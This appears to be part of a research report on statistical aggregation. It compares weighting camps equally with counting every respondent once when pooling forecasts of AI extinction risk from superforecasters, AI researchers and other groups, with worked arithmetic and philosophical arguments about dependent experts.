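| Weighting | Researchers' weight | Superforecasters' weight | Mean | Log-odds mean |
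|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Equal-camp | 50% | 50% | 5.2% | 2.0% |

Compared with pooling all individuals, weighting the camps equally divides the mean by 1.8 and the log-odds mean by about four here, but in the tournament it increased both. The superforecasters and their forecasts are the same in both cases. The direction changed only because the superforecasters were the larger camp in the tournament and are the smaller one here, so neither method is the cautious one in general.

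These merged numbers illustrate the weights and are not meant as estimates of risk. The researchers' question includes disempowerment as well as extinction, and its main version has no deadline. Adding a deadline seems to matter less than one might expect. AI Impacts gives some respondents a version limited to the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* reports that in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

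A camp with 5% of the weight may still move a median. Across all versions of the extinction question in the fourth survey, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered gave at least 10%, so the median is only narrowly 10%. Adding 88 superforecasters would push it below 10% unless at least 23 of them answered 10% or more (own arithmetic, allowing for rounding). That many high answers are unlikely in a group with a median of 0.38%. If few researchers gave answers between 5% and 10%, the merged median could drop to 5%. The survey's median may have jumped upward in the same way between 2023 and 2024, when it doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for 2023 to 18.3%.

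### Groups within the researcher surveys

If people who already worry about AI dominate these surveys, an analyst could put them in a separate camp and limit its weight. AI Impacts tested a version of this on the 2023 data by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. The subject was a particular interest for 10.3% of them, which is a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers. The median risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, so leaving out everyone who had thought about it more would not have changed the headline number.

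The breakdowns by place and employer also showed no unworried camp. The median was at least 5% in each group, whether people had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher risks than others but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the combined figure slightly.

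Correcting for non-response is different from equal-camp weighting. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, and they responded at 66% of the average rate, so they were roughly 7% of respondents. The correction would raise their weight to 10%, their share of the profession, while treating women and men as equal camps would raise it to 50%. If the women's mean estimate were 5 percentage points lower than the men's, the correction would lower the overall mean by about 0.2 points and equal camps would lower it by about 2.2 (own arithmetic). A survey statistician would normally make the correction because it brings the result closer to what a survey of the whole profession would show, but equal-camp weighting needs a different justification.

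### A small, worried camp beside a large one

There is also a recent example of the opposite arrangement, with a few very worried people alongside a large general sample. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, mostly leading figures in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

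About a year earlier, the 1,489 researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a mean of 18.2% on similar questions. Because both groups reported means, the combined mean can be calculated exactly. Weighting by headcount gives 18.8%, so including the attendees raises the researchers' mean by only 0.6 percentage points. Weighting the two camps equally gives 26.1%, with each attendee counting as much as 25 researchers (own arithmetic).

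Researchers could have made such comparisons years ago. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 2% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed only people in AI safety. A commenter on his *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected that knowing the survey came from him had swayed some respondents, and that the publicity had kept some people with high estimates from responding. Weighting camps equally would amplify such effects, as it would with the tournament's self-selected experts.

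*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. The article attributes the large gap between the audience and the researchers partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the question. An analyst who treated the two groups as equal camps would estimate the risk at about 33%, regardless of the size of the audience.

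### When the weighting matters

The table applies the earlier formula for two camps, which multiplies the imbalance in their sizes by the gap between their opinions, to several pairs (own arithmetic). The figures are medians, with two exceptions. The comparison with the summit attendees uses means, and the last row uses the group forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

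| Pair of camps and question | Weight gained by the smaller camp | Gap between the camps | Difference between the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: extinction from any cause | 3 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| Tournament: extinction from AI | 25 points | 2.6 points | 0.7 points |
| LEAP: year of AGI | 35 points | 3 years | 1 year |
| AI Impacts' researchers and tournament superforecasters | 45 points | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |
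| AI Impacts' researchers and summit attendees | 46 points | 15.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical forecasters | 0 | 19.9 points | 0 |

The choice of weights can change the mean of two camps only if they differ in both size and opinion. The widest disagreement in the table is in the adversarial collaboration, where eleven forecasters on one side predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI and eleven on the other predicted 0.12%. The weighting has no effect there because the camps are the same size. LEAP's camps differ greatly in size but nearly agree on AGI dates, so the weighting matters little there too.

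With three or more camps, weighting camps equally and pooling all individuals can give the same answer even when the camps differ in both size and opinion. The difference between the two results is the sum of each camp's change in weight times its mean estimate, and these terms can cancel. The results differ only if larger camps tend to hold higher or lower estimates than smaller ones, which statisticians measure as the covariance between camp size and camp mean. This covariance is zero for camps of 50, 100 and 150 people with mean estimates of 10%, 1% and 10%, so both methods give 7%.

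Medians follow the rule less closely. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) covers an older survey of four expert groups, with an answer scale that began in 2012. The groups' median years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050, which average 2047. The median of all individuals was 2040, the same as the earliest group's and at least eight years before the other three. The means were closer, at 2081 for all individuals and about 2083 or 2084 for the four groups weighted equally (own arithmetic).

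## The case for giving each camp one voice

The main reason to weight camps equally is that people in the same camp tend to make the same mistakes. Forecasters who trained together, read the same papers and argue with the same friends pick up many of the same facts and blind spots. An analyst can learn most of what such a camp knows from its first few members. The tenth adds little, but pooling all individuals gives each member the same weight.

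### Why followers add no evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more experts agree with. His counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a layperson who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it without checking.

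Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. How much an expert's belief in a hypothesis H should move a layperson depends on a likelihood ratio, the chance that the expert would believe H if it were true divided by the chance that she would believe it if it were false. For one expert, X, the ratio is

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the layperson multiplies this by

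P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A blind follower always agrees with X, so both probabilities are 1 and the second ratio is 1. Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y adopts X's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, because the ratio is still 1 (0.8/0.8). Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

For example, if an expert X is three times as likely to believe a hypothesis H when it is true as when it is false, a layperson who starts at even odds should move to 75% on learning that X believes H. If a second, equally reliable expert also believes H, the layperson should move to 90% if that expert is independent of X, but stay at 75% if the expert always copies X. If the second expert agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, their agreement should raise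 the estimate to 82% (own arithmetic).

A second expert's agreement counts only if she had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake. She might have run her own experiment, or she might have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked hard for objections and found none that worked. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could assume experts are independent until there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because the same person or group so often influences everyone in a field.

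This is an argument against weighting camps by size alone, but it doesn't show that two camps deserve equal weight. In Goldman's account, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one, depending on how much more reliable and independent of one another its members are. He would not, for instance, trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to have at least one kind of exception. If people are good at choosing whom to follow, a leader who is right will tend to attract more followers than one who is wrong, so the size of a leader's following is some evidence that the leader is right.

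### How much a camp is worth when its members share errors

Few forecasters are followers in Goldman's sense. The tournament's individual estimates of AI extinction risk varied far too much for everyone to have been copying a leader. A simple error model covers the cases between copying and full independence. On the log-odds scale, suppose that

forecast = truth + shared camp error + individual error

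"Truth" here means the log-odds that someone with all the available evidence would give, since the event will either happen or not. Each person's error is the sum of a camp error, shared by everyone in the camp, and an individual error. All camp and individual errors are independent of one another and average zero. Each person's total error has the same variance, σ². The within-camp correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from the camp error, so the camp error has variance ρσ² and the individual error has variance (1−ρ)σ².

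Averaging the forecasts of n members divides the individual part of the variance by n but does nothing to the shared part:

variance of the camp's average = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n = σ² × (1+(n−1)ρ)/n

An average of m fully independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the camp's effective number of forecasters:

m = n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.1, nine people are equivalent to 5.0 independent forecasters and ten are equivalent to 5.3. An 88th member adds only about 0.01. When ρ is 0.5, ten people are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the camp, so a camp is equivalent to at most ten independent forecasters when ρ is 0.1 and at most two when ρ is 0.5.

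The idea is old in operations research. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) covers experts who all have the same error variance, a, and the same error covariance, c. As more experts join, the gain from averaging them instead of asking just one approaches a − c, because averaging does not remove the shared part, c.

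In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derived the same expression, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), from Bayes' rule for experts whom the analyst cannot tell apart. In Kahn's model, the correlation also determines how extreme the combined forecast should be. Suppose two perfectly calibrated experts give probabilities of 70% and 80% for an event with a prior probability of 50%. The combined forecast is 90% if their errors are independent and 76% if the correlation is 0.95 (own arithmetic). Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts. A method that assumed independence did as well as any other when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

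### The best weights for two camps

Now give camp A a weight of w and camp B a weight of 1−w. If V_A and V_B are the variances of the two camps' averages, the combined forecast has error variance

w² × V_A + (1−w)² × V_B

which is smallest when w = V_B/(V_A+V_B). Each camp's weight should therefore be inversely proportional to the variance of its average, and so directly proportional to its effective number of forecasters, n/(1+(n−1)ρ). If ρ is 0, this is just n, and headcount weighting is best. If ρ is 1, every camp is worth one forecaster, and equal-camp weighting is best. For any correlation in between, the best weights lie between those two.

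The table applies this to the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The combined estimate averages the camps' medians (0.38% and 3%) in log-odds, using the best weights. The last two columns show how much larger the error variance would be under the two simple methods (own arithmetic).

| ρ | Effective number, super-forecasters | Effective number, AI experts | Best weights | Combined estimate | Extra variance, headcount | Extra variance, equal-camp |
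|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 29 | 75 / 25 | 0.64% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 47 | 23 | 67.5 / 32.5 | 0.75% | 3% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 12 | 58 / 42 | 0.92% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 54 / 46 | 0.98% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 51 / 49 | 1.06% | 24% | 0% |

A small amount of shared error within camps is enough to make equal-camp weighting more accurate than pooling all individuals. With these camp sizes, the threshold is a ρ of about 0.022, which means that about 2% of the variance in people's errors comes from their camp.

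Equal-camp weighting wastes information when ρ is near zero, but a sample of 117 people then gives a precise average anyway. Headcount weighting does badly when ρ is high and the average is already imprecise. For ρ between 0 and 1, the largest penalty for using equal camps is 0.003σ² and the largest penalty for using headcounts is 0.127σ², over 40 times as much. This difference alone gives an analyst who has no idea what ρ is a decent reason to choose equal camps.

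But neither choice makes the combined estimate precise. If ρ = 0.1 and individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 log-odds units (roughly the spread of the tournament's forecasts), a typical error of one standard deviation in the combined estimate makes its odds wrong by a factor of 2.7 under the best weights and 2.9 under headcount weighting.

The choice of weights matters more when the camps differ more in size. With ρ at 0.1, the best weights for AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers and the 88 superforecasters would be 52% and 48%, and weighting by headcount instead would increase the error variance by 72% (own arithmetic).

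### The same problem in medical statistics

Medical statisticians face this choice when they combine clinical trials of different sizes. In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, they assume that every trial measures the same effect, so a trial with ten times as many patients gets roughly ten times the weight. In a random-effects meta-analysis, they allow the effect to vary and weight each trial in proportion to 1/(τ²+v), where v is the trial's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the effects between trials.

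Replacing trials with camps, τ² with ρσ² and v with (1−ρ)σ²/n gives exactly the weights in the table. When the trials differ a lot from one another, τ² is much larger than v, so a trial's size hardly affects its weight.

A meta-analyst can be content to estimate the average of the trials' varying effects, but a forecaster wants the truth. The average of the camps is a good guide to the truth only if the errors that members of each camp share tend to cancel out between camps. Another well-known drawback of random-effects weights is that they increase the influence of small trials, even biased ones. The tournament's self-selected AI experts might be a small, biased group of this kind.

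### A rough estimate of shared error in the tournament

Everyone who answered the extinction question was estimating the same thing, so two forecasts differ only because their errors differ. The gap between the camps' medians, which is 2.1 log-odds units, can therefore be used to make a rough estimate of ρ. If each camp's shared error has variance ρσ², the squared gap should average about twice that, so ρσ² is about 2.1²/2 = 2.2.

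The total spread comes from the annual risks that Grilo calculated in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024). Among the non-zero answers, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. The natural logarithm of 489,000 is 13.1, and those two percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is about 4.0 log-odds units (13.1/3.29) and the variance σ² is about 16.

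Dividing 2.2 by 16 gives a ρ of 0.14. Some of the gap would have arisen by chance even if neither camp had a shared error, because the camps are finite samples of people who disagree widely. Allowing for this lowers ρ to roughly 0.1 (this report's calculation). At that value, the best weights are 54/46 and the combined estimate is 0.98%, much closer to the equal-camp figure of 1.07% than to the headcount figure of 0.64%.

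All of this is approximate because the medians stand in for averages, the forecasts were not normally distributed, and Grilo's figures include experts in fields other than AI. Counting the seven zeros as very small probabilities would increase the total spread and lower ρ. But headcount weighting would be the better method only if ρ were less than a quarter of its estimated value.

The participants' behaviour also suggests that the errors are shared. Karger and colleagues say that the camps' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling among ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions so distant that they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer. Strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. If this explanation is right, shared errors are larger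 on questions about 2100 than on questions about next year, and an analyst who measured ρ on short-run questions would probably underestimate it for long-run ones.

### Recruitment decides the headcount

Another argument for weighting camps equally holds even if the members of a camp make independent errors. A camp's size depends on the organizers' budget and mailing lists, who had time over the summer, and who lost interest and left. These factors have little to do with how much the camp knows. In the tournament, dropout alone raised the superforecasters' share of participants from 53% to 65%.

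If the organizers had recruited ten times as many superforecasters, and the median of the 880 was still 0.38%, the headcount log-odds mean would fall from 0.64% to 0.41%. If they had instead recruited ten times as many AI experts with a median of 3%, it would rise to 1.86%. The organizers could therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than four through recruitment alone, without any forecaster changing their mind. The equal-camp estimate would be 1.07% in all three cases (own arithmetic).

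In the error model with ρ at 0.1, recruiting 880 superforecasters instead of 88 raises their effective number from 9.1 to 9.9 and their best weight from 54% to 56%. Weighting by headcount would raise their weight from 75% to 97%.

Under headcount weighting, the estimate depends on how many people are recruited from each camp, which can skew it even when everyone acts in good faith. A group that wanted a high or low estimate could also get one deliberately by advertising for forecasters where people who share its view are likely to see it. Weighting camps equally removes the incentive to pack a camp, but a group could still gain influence by creating a new one.

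The recruitment argument is weaker when a camp's size measures something relevant. If a survey drew a random sample of everyone who works on AI, the share of respondents from each subfield would reflect the make-up of the profession, and an analyst might want to keep those proportions. Even if a 75/25 split is an accident of recruitment, justifying a 50/50 weighting still requires the claim about shared errors or some reason to think that the camps are equally knowledgeable.

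### Where the argument is weakest

Two camps are far too few to estimate shared error well, because they provide only one gap, which could be large or small by luck. A standard 90% confidence interval for the tournament's ρ runs from about 0.02 to 0.98 (own arithmetic), nearly the whole possible range. Its lower end is just below the point where headcount weighting becomes more accurate.

Looking at more questions helps less than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, so the gaps on different questions partly reflect the same disagreement. The camps were also furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which suggests that no single value of ρ fits every topic.

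Equal weights are also a poor approximation when one camp is tiny. They work for camps of 88 and 29 because both numbers are well above 1/ρ, which is ten if ρ is 0.1. With the same ρ, camps of eight and two should get 72% and 28% of the weight, which is closer to their headcounts than to equal shares. A lone expert facing 88 superforecasters should get about 10%, but giving each camp one voice would give that expert half.

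The two camps' errors may also not be equally large. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the camps were similarly accurate on short-run questions, which partly supports assuming equal errors, but that similarity may not carry over to 2100. If the superforecasters' error variance were half the AI experts', and ρ were 0.1 in both camps, the superforecasters should get 70% of the weight, close to their headcount share. If the ratio were reversed, they should get 37% (own arithmetic). A modest difference in reliability can therefore matter more than anything in the table.

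Close agreement within a camp isn't always a sign of shared error, either. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) analyses experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts and take them into account before reporting to a decision-maker. If 88 people with independent errors all see one another's estimates and each reports the group's average, and another 29 people do the same, both camps will be unanimous. This looks like ρ = 1, but the larger camp's number contains three times as much information, so the best weights are again 75/25.

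The tournament's participants saw one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the similarity in their answers. The effect can't have been large, because the final forecasts varied widely. But an analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone whether a camp's members agree because they pooled what they knew or because they all made the same mistake.

A deeper objection to averaging applies when the camps know different things. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of a patient who sees two doctors. One looks only at a brain scan or similar image, the other only at a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than that, but any weighted average of the two forecasts is still 90%.

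If superforecasters and AI experts hold separate evidence in this way, the analyst should combine the evidence, and the result depends on the probability both camps started from. If both started at 10% and moved independently to 0.38% and 3%, the combined risk is 0.1%. If both started at 0.1%, the combined risk is 10.5% (own arithmetic). Both results are outside the range of 0.38% to 3%, so no weighted average of the two camps could produce them. The camps share too many arguments for this model to be realistic, but it shows how much the case for weighting camps equally depends on averaging being the right method.

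Finally, the model treats the camps' errors as independent, which matters for the weights when there are three or more camps. If people in two of three camps read the same things and make the same mistakes, giving each camp a third of the weight counts those mistakes twice, and weights nearer to 25/25/50 would be better.

Weighting can't correct an error that every camp shares, and such an error doesn't change which weights are best. If all forecasters' odds are ten times too low, the combined odds are also ten times too low, because the weights add up to 1. The shared error doesn't affect the gap between the camps, so it can't be detected from the estimate of ρ.

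Bias from information that forecasters share "does not diminish as the size of the crowd increases", according to *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024). Rilling's remedy is to ask people for their own estimate and their guess at everyone else's average estimate, then calculate three times the average estimate minus twice the average guess. If people say 60 on average and expect others to say 55, the corrected figure is 70. Rilling reasons that people with private information know that others lack it, so the difference between the two averages points away from what everyone already knew. The method beat the simple mean in all twelve experiments Rilling analysed, on subjects such as calorie counts, biased coins and basketball games.

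The tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, so an analyst could try a similar correction on AI risk. The result would be hard to trust because the method relies on people judging their peers reasonably well, and strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Such overestimates would push the corrected figure down regardless of the actual risk.

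## The case for counting every respondent once

To weight camps equally, an analyst must first decide how to divide the respondents into camps. The forecasts don't determine that division, and two analysts who choose different divisions will get different estimates from the same answers. The main argument for headcount weighting is that it gives the same estimate however the respondents are divided.

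### Moving the lines between camps

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament divided its 169 participants into superforecasters and experts, and sorted the experts into five fields. An analyst could therefore treat the tournament as having two camps or six. The table shows how much weight one person gets under each scheme (own arithmetic).

| Participant | Number | Headcount | Two equal camps | Six equal camps |
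|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 89 | 0.59% | 0.56% | 0.19% |
| AI expert | 32 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 0.52% |
| General expert on long-run risks | 15 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 1.11% |
| Biological risk expert | 12 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 1.39% |
| Nuclear expert | 12 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 1.39% |
| Climate expert | 9 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 1.85% |

When six camps are weighted equally, a climate expert counts almost ten times as much as a superforecaster and three and a half times as much as an AI expert, even on a question about AI. This happens only because so few climate experts took part. If four of the nine had dropped out, each of the remaining five would have had 3.3% of the total weight.

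Few analysts would want that result, but weighting camps equally allows it. Someone who prefers two camps to six needs a separate argument about which people share errors. Forecasts hardly differed between the professions on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is evidence against treating those professions as separate camps.

How an analyst divides respondents into camps also changes the estimates. The next table uses the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.38% and 3% respectively. Its figures are this report's own calculations, based on the assumption that each part of a split camp keeps the whole camp's median.

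| Camps | Equal-camp mean | Headcount mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters; AI experts | 1.69% | 1.03% |
| Two groups of superforecasters; AI experts | 1.25% | 1.03% |
| Superforecasters; AI experts in industry; AI experts in universities | 2.13% | 1.03% |
| Every respondent a separate camp | 1.03% | 1.03% |

More extreme divisions would change the equal-camp mean even more, without changing anyone's forecast. The mean would be 0.41% if every superforecaster were a separate camp and the AI experts stayed together, and 2.91% if every AI expert were a separate camp and the superforecasters stayed together.

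A defender of equal camps can point to the last row of the table and reply that headcount weighting is the same as equal-camp weighting with 117 camps of one person each, a division that makes sense only if no two respondents share an error. This is true, so headcount weighting also relies on an assumption. But the analyst doesn't have to decide who resembles whom, and readers can check the weighting without knowing how the analyst sorted people.

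### Replacing a group by its average

A theorem about averages makes a similar point in mathematical form. In 1930 two mathematicians, Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo, independently worked out which functions behave like means. In Kolmogorov's version, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* adapts to forecasting, a mean M has to meet four conditions:

- M is continuous, and it rises whenever one of the numbers rises.
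- The order of the numbers makes no difference.
- If all the numbers are the same, M equals that number.
- Replacing any k of the numbers with k copies of their own mean leaves M unchanged.

The only functions that meet all four have the form

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n)

where f is a continuous, strictly increasing function. If f(x) = x, this is the ordinary mean. If f(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), it is the log-odds mean. Both give every number the same weight, so both are headcount rules. Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, have since shown that continuity follows from the other conditions, so nobody needs to assume it.

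Mathematicians often call the fourth condition associativity, but that name covers two different ideas. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, separates them. Kolmogorov's condition repeats each group's mean once for every member of the group:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = M(k copies of the first group's mean, n−k copies of the second group's mean)

The other condition counts each group's mean only once:

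M(x₁, …, xₙ) = M(first group's mean, second group's mean)

To weight two camps equally, an analyst averages the mean forecast of each camp. If eight forecasters in one camp put the risk at 1% and two in the other put it at 20%, this gives 10.5%, whereas the mean of all ten forecasts is 4.8%. The two methods give the same result only if the camps are the same size or have the same mean.

Equal-camp weighting passes Kolmogorov's test when the replaced forecasters all come from one camp, but fails when they come from two camps of different sizes. Suppose one forecaster from each camp in the example compromises, moving from 1% and 20% to 10.5%. The headcount mean stays at 4.8%, but the equal-camp mean falls from 10.5% to 8.7% (own arithmetic). Although the two forecasters moved equally far in opposite directions, the equal-camp mean falls because the member of the small camp counts four times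 as much.

The equal-camp mean also fails the second condition, that the order of the forecasts should not affect the result. If the same two people swapped forecasts, the headcount mean would again stay the same, but the equal-camp mean would fall to 6.9%. Marichal notes that an analyst needs this condition when combining the opinions of anonymous experts. Someone who received the ten forecasts without names or camp labels could calculate the headcount mean but not the equal-camp mean.

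This proves less than it may seem to, because the second condition already assumes that everybody deserves the same weight, which a defender of equal camps denies. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* extends the theorem to weighted forecasts. A natural requirement in that version is that a merged group carry the sum of its members' weights. An analyst who had measured people's reliability and found that the two members of the small camp deserved four times the weight of the others could meet that requirement, because those weights would stay with the people however anyone grouped them.

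When every camp gets equal weight, a respondent's weight can change if the camps are redrawn. With three camps, each has a third of the weight. If the analyst merges two of them, the merged camp should have two thirds, but the rule gives it half. The theorem therefore rules out weights that depend on how respondents are grouped, but it can allow unequal weights.

Studies of AI risk often pool all individuals and report the median, which the theorem doesn't support. For example, the median of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% is 3%, but replacing the top three estimates with three copies of their own median, 4%, raises the overall median to 4%.

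### The cost in precision

Suppose that all forecasters make independent errors with the same variance, σ². Averaging 117 of them equally gives an error variance of σ²/117. Weighting 88 and 29 of them as equal camps gives

(1/4) × (σ²/88 + σ²/29) = σ²/87

which is about 34% higher. Equal weighting therefore wastes the equivalent of 30 forecasters. In fact, the combined estimate would be very slightly less precise than the average of the 88 superforecasters alone, so asking the AI experts would have made it worse. With two camps and independent errors, this happens whenever one camp is more than three times as large as the other.

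For any two camps, equal weighting multiplies the variance by N²/(4 × n_A × n_B). The cost is negligible when the camps are similar in size and grows quickly when they aren't (own arithmetic):

| Camps | Sizes | Extra variance from equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| All tournament superforecasters and experts | 89 and 80 | 0.3% |
| Respondents on extinction from AI | 88 and 29 | 34% |
| All tournament participants in six camps | 89, 32, 15, 12, 12 and 9 | 82% |
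| AI Impacts' researchers and tournament superforecasters | 1,580 and 88 | 400% |

The third row uses the same 169 people as the first but divides the experts by field, making six camps. Weighting the camps equally then increases the variance by 82%, compared with almost nothing in the first row, because the average of nine climate experts is noisy and gets a sixth of the weight.

This argument depends on the doubtful assumption that respondents are independent. Correlation within the tournament's camps was probably high enough to make weighting the camps equally more accurate.

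Even if individual errors are fully independent, the extra 34% of variance from weighting camps equally does little harm here. If those errors have a standard deviation of 4 log-odds units, the combined odds would typically be off by a factor of 1.45 under headcount weighting and 1.53 under equal camp weighting (own arithmetic). Noise is a much stronger objection to equal weighting when camps are tiny, because one or two unusual people can move the result. With six equally weighted camps, a climate expert who raised a forecast from zero to 50% would raise the combined mean by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points under headcount weighting.

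### Whether dependent believers add anything

Goldman argued against counting heads on the grounds that a follower who always agrees with a guru adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion. Two philosophers have replied that such followers' opinions can still carry some weight.

David Coady published his reply in 2006. According to *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language review of the debate, he objects that Goldman's proof holds the guru's reliability fixed while the layperson learns about the followers. A layperson is usually unsure how reliable the guru is, and sensible people's choice to follow him is evidence about that. Coady's example is a weather forecaster whose admirers know his record. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves.

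Suppose a layperson thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If rain starts out 50% likely, a forecast of rain makes it 70% likely. She then learns that a neighbour repeats whatever this forecaster says, and that the neighbour is four times as likely to follow a good forecaster as a useless one. The chance of rain rises to 82%. A second such neighbour who chose the forecaster independently would raise it to 88% (own arithmetic).

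So Goldman's principle fails in this case, but however many neighbours follow the forecaster, the chance of rain can't rise above 90%, which is how often a good forecaster is right. Two good forecasters who independently predicted rain would raise it to 99%. Coady offers only a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He accepts some truth behind Goldman's principle, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who went before them and keep their own information to themselves.

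Jennifer Lackey's reply, "Disagreement and Belief Dependence: Why Numbers Matter", is a chapter in the 2013 collection *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. According to the collection's introduction (Christensen and Lackey 2013), it argues against the common assumption that several equally qualified people who disagree with you should carry more weight than one only if their beliefs are independent.

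Lackey distinguishes relying on someone autonomously from relying on them blindly. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), illustrates the difference with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks the answer, or at least checks that Beth is good at logic, he relies on her autonomously and his agreement adds some support, but if he copies blindly, it adds none. Lackey argues that someone who forms beliefs so irrationally isn't Beth's equal, which makes a general rule that dependent opinions are worthless unnecessary.

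A check that catches only some mistakes can still make an answer more reliable. Suppose Beth gets five answers in six right, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without introducing any of his own. On a yes-or-no question, Beth's answer alone is 83% likely to be right. If Chad agrees after checking it, that rises to 91%. If he were instead as accurate as Beth and had reached the same answer independently, it would be 96% (own arithmetic).

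Barnett accepts much of this but argues that Lackey still needs a rule about dependence. In his counterexample, Dawn tells male chicks from female ones by their head movements, while millions of other people do so by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance. The millions together therefore carry no more weight than Dawn alone, even though they are rational and may never have met one another.

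Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. By that standard, forecasters within each of the tournament's camps were far from completely dependent on one another. Knowing one superforecaster's estimate of AI risk would not have let anyone predict another's, so each extra answer could carry some information.

None of the three philosophers gives a reason to think the extra answers carry as much information as independent ones. Headcount weighting gives Coady's followers and Lackey's careful copyist a full vote each, although their answers are worth only part of one. After the tournament, one biology expert recalled simply going with what everyone else was predicting on the AI questions. Pooling all 80 experts with the superforecasters would give that forecast the same weight as an AI researcher's.

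### People who don't fit their camp

A camp's average can hide most of the disagreement. If errors within a camp have a correlation of about 0.1, then about nine tenths of their variance comes from differences between individuals in the same camp. Some superforecasters gave extinction from AI a probability of zero, while another wrote that he had tried, without much success, to convince the others that recent progress in AI was more than hype. Counting them as one respondent implies a common view that they didn't have.

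However, wide variation is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers often differ from hers, and he is right more often than not, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing from his. Something milder may have happened in the tournament. One participant thought that about an eighth of his group had borrowed the structure of a published estimate of AI risk and filled in their own numbers. Their forecasts would vary, but they would all share any flaw in the structure.

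A more practical problem with weighting camps equally is that some respondents could reasonably go in either one. A superforecaster who also works on AI would have 0.57% of the total weight as one of 88 superforecasters and 1.7% as one of 30 AI experts, so an administrative decision could triple her influence. Counting every respondent once would give her 0.85% in either camp.

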